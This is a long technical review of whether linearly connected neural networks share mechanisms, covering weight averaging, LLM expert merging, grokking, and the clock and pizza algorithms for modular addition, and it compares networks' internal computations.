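Averaging the weights of two networks gives the midpoint of the line between them, so research on weight averaging is also evidence about connectivity. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned ResNet-50 repeatedly from the same ImageNet weights, varying the learning rate, the data order and other settings, then averaged the weights of all the runs. In one test, they trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects, and tested on artistic images of the same objects. The run that did best on validation data scored 62.9%, and the network with the averaged weights of twenty runs scored 67.3%.

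To explain the improvement, they split the expected squared error of an average of M networks into parts:

error ≈ bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M−1)/M) · covariance.

The bias is the error of the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how far single runs scatter around that mean, and the covariance measures how far two runs deviate from it in the same direction. If all the runs make the same predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging doesn't reduce the error. If the covariance is half the variance, averaging two networks removes a quarter of the variance. The approximation holds when the networks' weights are close enough that averaging them has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions.

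Squared loss makes the connection with barriers explicit. Let a and b be the two networks' outputs for an input whose correct output is y, and suppose that the network at point t on the line outputs the blend (1−t)a + tb. Its loss is exactly

(1−t)(a−y)² + t(b−y)² − t(1−t)(a−b)².

The first two terms give the straight line between the end losses, and the third lowers the loss further below that line the more the networks disagree. Disagreement alone therefore produces a dip, not a barrier. This is why the linear boat classifiers had no barrier relative to the straight line, even for a boat on a road. A barrier means that the networks between the two ends no longer behave like a blend of them. This can happen between networks with the same mechanism, as with the two networks for |x|, and need not happen between networks with different mechanisms.

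Ramé and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For each pair of networks, they compared the number of unshared mistakes with the number of shared ones. The less the mistakes overlapped, the more accurate the averaged network was relative to its members. Averaging runs with different training objectives also helped. Accuracy on the artistic images rose to 68.4% when they averaged ordinary training runs with runs of Mixup (which trains on blends of two images) and Coral (which makes the features of different image styles statistically alike).

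When the networks were trained with extreme settings, or their final layers started from different random weights, their average was sometimes worse than the individual networks. Connected networks can make different mistakes, but there seems to be a limit to how much they can differ and still average well.

Ramé and colleagues also identify a kind of data for which averaging fails. In ColoredMNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, and this relationship is reversed in testing. Every run learns to use the colour, so the error comes from bias, which averaging does not reduce.

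### Averaging networks that rely on different cues

Averaging can help against misleading cues if there are many of them and each network relies on different ones. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. Given a brown dog on grass, they produce these scores:

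| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network that uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but the average is right, because the networks agree about the shape and are misled in different directions.

Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer model with three classes. Each network learns two reliable features and three cues, and the two networks share no features. Suppose each cue points to a random class at test time. A single network is then wrong whenever all three of its cues point to the same wrong class. It is also wrong half the time when two cues point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, because the correct class is tied with the first. Counting these cases gives an error rate of 5/27, or about 19%. Lin and colleagues' formula gives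 1/9, which seems to leave out some of the ties. For the average of the two networks, both their formula and a direct count give an error rate of 35/729, or about 5%.

The same model shows what happens on the line between the two networks. On training data, the first network gives the correct class a score of 5 and the other classes 0, and so does the second. Because the networks share no features, the network at point t gives the correct class a score of

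5 · [(1−t)² + t²].

This is 2.5 at the midpoint and never reaches zero, so every network on the line classifies the training data correctly. Only the confidence changes, which raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.01 at the ends to 0.15 in the middle. Doubling the midpoint's outputs would remove the rise, much as rescaling the outputs did for the very wide networks that Ito and co-authors studied. So two networks that use entirely different features can have no barrier in accuracy and only a small one in loss.

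For trained networks, Lin and colleagues examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Wortsman and co-authors had shown in 2022 that a network on the line between the two can be better than both. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and the like) | ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | Average of five shifted datasets |
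|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| Interpolated | 81.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |

On all the shifted datasets, the interpolated network was right about many images that both the original and the fine-tuned network got wrong, as in the example of the brown dog. Lin and colleagues used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. It highlighted different parts for the original and fine-tuned networks, and a wider range of parts for the interpolated one.

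This is the closest that either study comes to showing different features and no barrier in the same pair of trained networks, but it falls short. The measurements are of accuracy rather than loss, and they cover only one point on the line. The original CLIP is 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned copy, so the two are not really minimizers on the same dataset. GradCAM shows where the influential features are in an image, but not whether changing one of them would change the network's answer.

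A second experiment gives better evidence about which features networks use. Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits. In training, the colour of every patch indicated the digit. They trained two networks from different starting weights and report that each learned to use only some of the patches. When they broke the link between patch and digit with a probability of 70%, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and the average of their predictions scored 78.6%. With a single patch, both networks learned the same cue and averaging gained little, which matches Ramé and colleagues' result for ColoredMNIST. But this experiment averaged predictions, not weights, so it does not show whether there was a barrier between the two networks.

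In their main experiments, Ramé and colleagues measured neither the loss barrier nor the features that the networks used. They relied on earlier findings that networks fine-tuned from the same weights are linearly connected. Neither study therefore provides a full counterexample, but an experiment with the coloured patches could. Two copies of a network could share the first part of their training, finish it separately, and then be tested on images in which one patch at a time has a random colour. If the copies responded to different patches and had no barrier between them on the training data, this would show that ordinary trained networks can use different mechanisms even with no barrier between them.

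### Experts for different tasks

Language models fine-tuned for different jobs behave differently. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* measures barriers between such models, called experts. The researchers started from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights and trained separate copies for mathematics, programming, following instructions, languages other than English, and refusing harmful requests. Training changed only a low-rank adapter, which limits each weight update to rank 16 or less.

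They trained each expert for five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. The average barrier between pairs of experts grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. They conclude that the low rank of the updates keeps the experts in the basin of the original model. They did not train experts without the low-rank restriction, so the small learning task or the shared starting point could also explain the result.

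Whether 0.35 is small depends on the comparison. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy per token (a word or part of a word), an increase of 0.35 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 30%. The effect of longer training on the merged models depended on the merging method. When all five experts were simply averaged, the merged models' accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points by the end of the longest training. For the largest model, accuracy in mathematics was 64.8% when the experts had trained for a quarter of the reference time and 20.3% when they had trained for five times as long. The share of harmful requests that the merged model refused fell from 25.5% at the reference time to 6%. Low barriers between pairs of experts do not rule out such declines, because the average of all five does not lie on the line between any two. TIES, which discards small weight changes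 and resolves conflicts in sign among the rest before combining them, generally worked best with experts trained well past the reference time. With TIES, the largest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 60.3% at a quarter of the reference time to 66.7% at three times the reference time.

It is also unclear what "the same basin" means here. Linear connectivity is a relation between two minimizers on one dataset, and a mathematics expert and a refusal expert have no such dataset in common. The paper does not state which data the researchers used to measure the loss, and the choice changes what the barrier means:

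- On mathematics problems, one end of the line has a low loss and the other probably has a higher one. The researchers subtract the average of the end losses, so a loss that climbs evenly from 0.5 to 1.2 counts as a barrier of 0.35 although it never rises above the worse end.
- On a mixture of both tasks, a fall in loss on one task can cancel a rise on the other.
- On general text, a low barrier would mean only that neither expert has lost the abilities of the original model.

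In each of these cases, a low barrier would show at most that fine-tuning has left both experts close to a common starting point, not that they solve problems in the same way.

### Small differences and equally simple features

Some connected networks differ in more than minor ways, so the inference can't be defended by saying that the differences are always small. The loss on HANS-LO varied considerably along the line between connected BERT models. Retraining only the last layer, which cannot produce a barrier, removed most of the errors caused by a planted digit. Fine-tuning CLIP lowered its accuracy on difficult photographs by 13 points. Other connected networks appear to differ only slightly. Hepburn and colleagues found an overlap in mistakes, and fine-tuned image classifiers that stayed connected to their original kept its cue. No measurement so far gives a general limit on how much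 two connected networks can differ.

A second reply is that Lubana and colleagues allow an exception for features of similar complexity. The coloured patches are equally simple by design, so a connected pair of networks that used different patches would not contradict the theorem.

But Lubana and colleagues considered this exception infeasible in practice because they expected training to pick up all such features at once. Lin and colleagues' networks did not pick them all up, since each used only some of the 32 patches. If such networks can be connected, the exception can occur in practice.

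The reply also makes the inference much less useful. If the inference covers only differences in complexity, we cannot tell from a missing barrier between two animal classifiers whether one uses the background and the other the fur. The narrower inference is also hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity for natural features. Without something like the bands in the artificial data, a defender could explain any counterexample by declaring the two features equally complex.

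### How two surveys state the inference

Two surveys from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from Lubana and colleagues' paper. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) write that the paper shows that low-loss linear connectivity implies similar computational mechanisms, and that simple interpolation paths cannot connect models that rely on fundamentally different features. Their summary is close to the wording of the earlier workshop version, but it goes further than the evidence. Lubana and colleagues did connect networks that rely on different features, using simple quadratic curves, and they tested only a few kinds of planted cue.

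Song and Zheng also give a reason to doubt the inference. They quote a standard bound on the loss at the midpoint between two trained networks:

L(midpoint) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (β/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where β is a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. The bound depends only on the curvature and on the distance between the networks. If two networks are close enough, there can be no substantial rise at the midpoint, whatever features they use. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the most important reason why fine-tuned language models are connected, and Yao and colleagues likewise note that linear connectivity typically requires either shared early training or alignment. A missing barrier may therefore reflect how two models were made more than how they work.

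Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the conjecture in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. On their reading, a barrier between two checkpoints (saved states of a network) "suggests" that their mechanisms differ, but its absence "does not guarantee that their mechanisms are the same". They rely on Lubana and colleagues' results and add no test of their own. Their wording is weaker than the conjecture, under which two networks must have different mechanisms if no symmetry removes the barrier between them.

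## Different algorithms for modular addition

Lubana and colleagues' criterion compares how networks respond to altered inputs, so two networks can meet it even if they compute their answers differently. For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out from the trained weights how networks compute their answers. The best studied of these tasks is modular addition, where a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, 10 + 3 modulo 12 is 1, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

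A network for this task receives two numbers from 0 to p−1 as arbitrary symbols and gives a score to each of the p possible answers. For p = 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

### Grokking

Networks trained on part of the table of sums often memorize that part first and get the rest right only much later. Researchers at OpenAI first reported this delay, known as grokking, in 2022. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) reproduced grokking in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, using a two-layer transformer trained on half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. The network got every training sum right after about 1,000 passes through the data, when its training loss was about 0.002. By the time its accuracy on the other half approached 99%, its training loss had fallen to about 0.0002 because the network had become more confident in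 its answers.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network has learned by the end of training. They divided training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation.

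### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' networks appeared to add angles, a method now known as the clock algorithm:

1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa).
2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates: cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and similarly for the sine.
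3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For 10 + 3 on the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The second step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a transformer's attention layer can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, also trained transformers with constant attention, which can only add the two vectors. They concluded that these networks use another method, the pizza algorithm:

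1. Place the numbers on a circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).
4. Give each answer c the score |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

For 10 + 3, the midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, and doubling the angle gives 30°. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The areas closest to each line look like a pair of pizza slices.

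Absolute values are enough to approximately double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the two-neuron network for |x|.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the twelve-hour clock, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 9 and 3, the centre, although their sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but for the pairs closest to opposite, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is only about 0.03. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's input vectors, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got all of them right.

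Two measures distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to each of the two input vectors affect a score. In the pizza algorithm the effects are the same, because only the sum of the vectors matters. In the clock algorithm they usually differ, because the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is low for the pizza algorithm, where that score depends on a − b through the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

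| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 33.4% | 0.85 |

### Whether these are two algorithms

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouping neurons by frequency and looking at the inputs to their activation functions. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, which formed the filled disc that one gets by adding two points on a circle. The clock algorithm would produce only the edge of the disc. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

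*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks at a more abstract level. A group of neurons with frequency 15 responds about equally to numbers 4 apart, because 59/15 is about 3.9, so its response shows roughly where the sum falls in a repeating cycle of four. Combining groups with different cycles identifies the sum, much as the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14.

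The new analyses do not show that the two networks are identical, since they still scored very differently on Zhong and colleagues' measures. The networks could be using two versions of one algorithm or two algorithms that share a first step. Zhong and colleagues' account also has a gap. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes, they listed the outputs for every input to check that the neurons double the angle, but did not derive this from the weights. Here too, whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

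### The same responses from different computations

A clock network and a pizza network that are correct on all 3,481 inputs satisfy Lubana and colleagues' criterion for mechanistic similarity, however they compute the answer. We can describe each input by its sum s and its difference d, because together these determine both numbers when p is odd. If we randomize d and keep s, we only swap inputs that have the same correct answer, so the average loss over the complete table cannot change. Every network is therefore invariant to d. If we randomize s but keep the old label, as the criterion requires, both networks are right on only about 1 in 59 inputs. Neither is invariant to s, so the two networks have the same invariances.

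Looking at confidence separately for each difference between the two numbers could reveal more, since the pizza algorithm's scores shrink when the numbers are nearly opposite. But this would not distinguish the clock algorithm from a network that stores the clock's scores for all 3,481 pairs in a lookup table. The two would produce identical scores for every possible input, so no counterfactual input could separate them, even though their internal computations differ.

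Networks can also use the same algorithm with different components. Nanda and colleagues found the same general algorithm in all five of their main runs, but the number of frequencies varied. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that the frequencies are random and depend on the seed.

We can change a trained network's frequencies without retraining it. If a network is always right for p = 59, we can relabel its inputs and outputs so that it treats each number a as 4a. It then outputs the c for which 4c = 4a + 4b, which is still a + b. If the original frequencies were 17, 3 and 44, the new ones are 9, 12 and 58 (four times each, modulo 59). Reordering the hidden neurons cannot make the two networks match, because their neurons respond to different frequencies. The relabelling is a symmetry of modular addition, not of the architecture, so a barrier between the two networks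 would be evidence against Lubana and colleagues' Conjecture 1 if only exact architectural symmetries count.

### Memorizing and generalizing in one basin

During grokking, a single network changes from one mechanism to another. A forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, argues that this happens as the network moves down what looks like one basin. This contradicts a common picture in which each algorithm has its own basin and training has to find a way from the memorizing basin to the generalizing one. The post relies on Nanda and colleagues' finding that the generalizing circuit starts to form almost at the beginning of training, while memorization still determines nearly all the answers. The network improves at both memorizing and generalizing as it descends, but test loss drops noticeably only once the generalizing circuit is almost right.

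A simplified network with two adjustable weights, u and v, shows how this could work. The correct output is always 1. One part of the network outputs 1 on the training inputs and 0 on all other inputs, and a second part outputs 1 on every input. The network multiplies the first part's output by u and the second's by v, then adds the results. Its squared loss is (u+v−1)² on the training inputs and (v−1)² on the others. The network only memorizes at (u, v) = (1, 0) and only generalizes at (0, 1). Along the straight line from the first point to the second, the training loss is always zero and the loss on the other inputs falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Two different algorithms can therefore lie in one basin, even in the strict sense that there is no barrier on the straight line between them.

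The post does not show that trained networks behave this way, because it does not report the loss between a memorizing checkpoint and a generalizing one. The training run is weak evidence for a curved low-loss path, since the loss is already low when memorization is complete and continues to fall overall. But Tian and colleagues' training curve has repeated spikes, so the loss did not stay low throughout the run. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes earlier results in which the number of accessible solutions did not collapse between memorization and generalization. This suggests that no narrow passage separates them, but it is not evidence about the loss along the straight line between them.

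A commenter on the post objected that Lubana and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues had shown that two models lie in the same basin if and only if they generalize similarly, after allowing for reordering. The reply was that both papers concern straight lines, and that Lubana and colleagues easily found quadratic curves between dissimilar networks. The reply is right that there is no conflict if "basin" means a region joined by curves. Even for straight lines, the commenter's "if and only if" is too strong, as the variation within Juneja and colleagues' groups shows. The objection to Lubana and colleagues' proof of Proposition 2 comes from the same discussion.

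Another commenter defined a basin more narrowly, as a set of networks that are related by internal symmetries and share the same intermediate representations. On this view, a network enters another basin each time it develops a new piece of circuitry, and it passes through dozens of basins while it groks. But if networks must share an algorithm to belong to the same basin, the claim that each basin has one algorithm is true by definition and no longer predicts anything about the loss.

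### Curves between independently trained networks

Tian and colleagues looked for low-loss curves between ten pairs of transformers trained on addition modulo 97 from different starting weights. They moved one network towards the other a layer at a time, from the input vectors to the output layer, with rounds of further training and a loss threshold of 0.001. On all 9,409 sums, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, so at the worst point on a path the network got about 14 sums wrong.

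They conjecture that all the weight settings with a loss of at most 1.5×10⁻³ on this table form a single connected region. Ten successful searches support this for networks that training finds, but they acknowledge that this does not prove it for all settings. If the conjecture is true, a low-loss curve gives no information about mechanism on this task, because clock networks, pizza networks and lookup tables would all be in the same region, provided the architecture can implement them accurately enough.

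Tian and colleagues warn against confusing these curves with linear connectivity, which they say researchers usually study in copies that shared their early training or in aligned networks. They did not measure the loss on the straight lines between their own networks or classify the networks by algorithm.

Tian and colleagues explain grokking using two low-loss regions, one for the training sums and one for the held-out sums. A network that has only memorized the training sums is in the first region but not the second. In their account, grokking is a slow move into the overlap, and they think its root cause is that the two regions do not coincide. As evidence, they report an experiment in which they kept each pair of mirrored sums, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, together in either the training set or the held-out set. The training set still contained half of all the sums, but the networks did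 not generalize in any of ten runs with different seeds.

This experiment shows that the size of the training set does not determine whether a network groks, but is only indirect evidence about the geometry. A simpler explanation is that the mirrored sums gave the network less information. Tian and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. They counted a mirrored pair as covered if at least one of its sums was in the training set. In random splits, grokking appeared when coverage rose from 64% to 70%. When they controlled how many mirrored pairs stayed together, it appeared between 65% and 68% coverage.

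### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published a measurement of the loss barrier on the straight line between a clock network and a pizza network. Zhong and colleagues varied the architecture continuously. They replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1−α)J, where J is a matrix of ones, and trained a new network for each value of α. High values mostly led to clocks and low values to pizzas. Some networks trained at intermediate values may have used both algorithms, with different circles for each. These results show which algorithm training tends to find at each α, but they don't measure the loss between two trained networks.

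The closest measurement of a linear barrier is in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). The study perturbs a training run to create branches. It takes the weights of each branch and of the unperturbed run when each first reaches 95% test accuracy, and measures test loss at 51 points on the line between them. Both networks have already started to generalize, so the study does not compare memorization with generalization. It is also not designed to compare a network that uses the clock algorithm with one that uses the pizza algorithm.

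A direct test would compare a clock and a pizza network with the same value of α. Since α is not one of the weights, networks with different values have different architectures, and a line between their weights would not describe a path within either one. The best candidates are runs near the boundary where training switches between the two algorithms. The networks should also use the same frequencies. Otherwise a difference in frequencies alone could cause a barrier, and only a comparison with clock–clock and pizza–pizza pairs would reveal this. If there were no barrier between a clock and a pizza, then networks without a barrier between them would not necessarily share the same internal computation, unless one counts the two as the same algorithm.

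### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare internal computations directly. An interpretation, in their sense, is a high-level algorithm that describes how a network performs a task. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so their procedure, Congruity, uses a sample:

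1. Make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat both checks n times with new variants.
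4. Let s be the number of checks in which a network was closer to its own variant. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks are equivalent, each check is like tossing a coin, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They programmed six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same method, averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Changing the numbers in a list would rarely distinguish a sorting network from a counting one, since both nearly always classify the new list correctly.

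They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences where the model has to identify which of two people received something. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. They could not have made this comparison with a linear path, which requires two networks with the same architecture.

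Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between activations, R, limits the distance between interpretations, D, in both directions:

(R − e)/(λ + 1) ≤ D ≤ R + κ₁ + κ₂ + e′.

κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much networks with the same interpretation can differ, λ measures how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations, and e and e′ account for differences in output and approximation errors. If the interpretations are so abstract that very different networks implement the same one, κ₁ and κ₂ are large and similar activations no longer guarantee similar interpretations. The clock and pizza algorithms present the same difficulty, because they may differ as detailed procedures but agree at the level of combining cycles.

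The score can also be misleading. Suppose one network's variants are all very similar, the other network's variants differ widely, and the distance between the two networks falls in between. Then the first network is always closer to its own variant than to the second network, while the second is always closer to the first network than to its own variant. So s equals n and the score is a perfect 1, even though each check gave the same result every time.

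Sun and Toneva's main experiments do not include modular addition. On that task, congruity might make the opposite error and give a low score to two networks that use the same algorithm with different frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers, so no linear map can convert the input vectors of a network with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 into those of its relabelled copy with frequencies 9, 12 and 58. Changing only irrelevant components would also never produce a variant with new frequencies. Testing whether congruity can distinguish a clock from a pizza would therefore require networks with matching frequencies, as in the barrier test.
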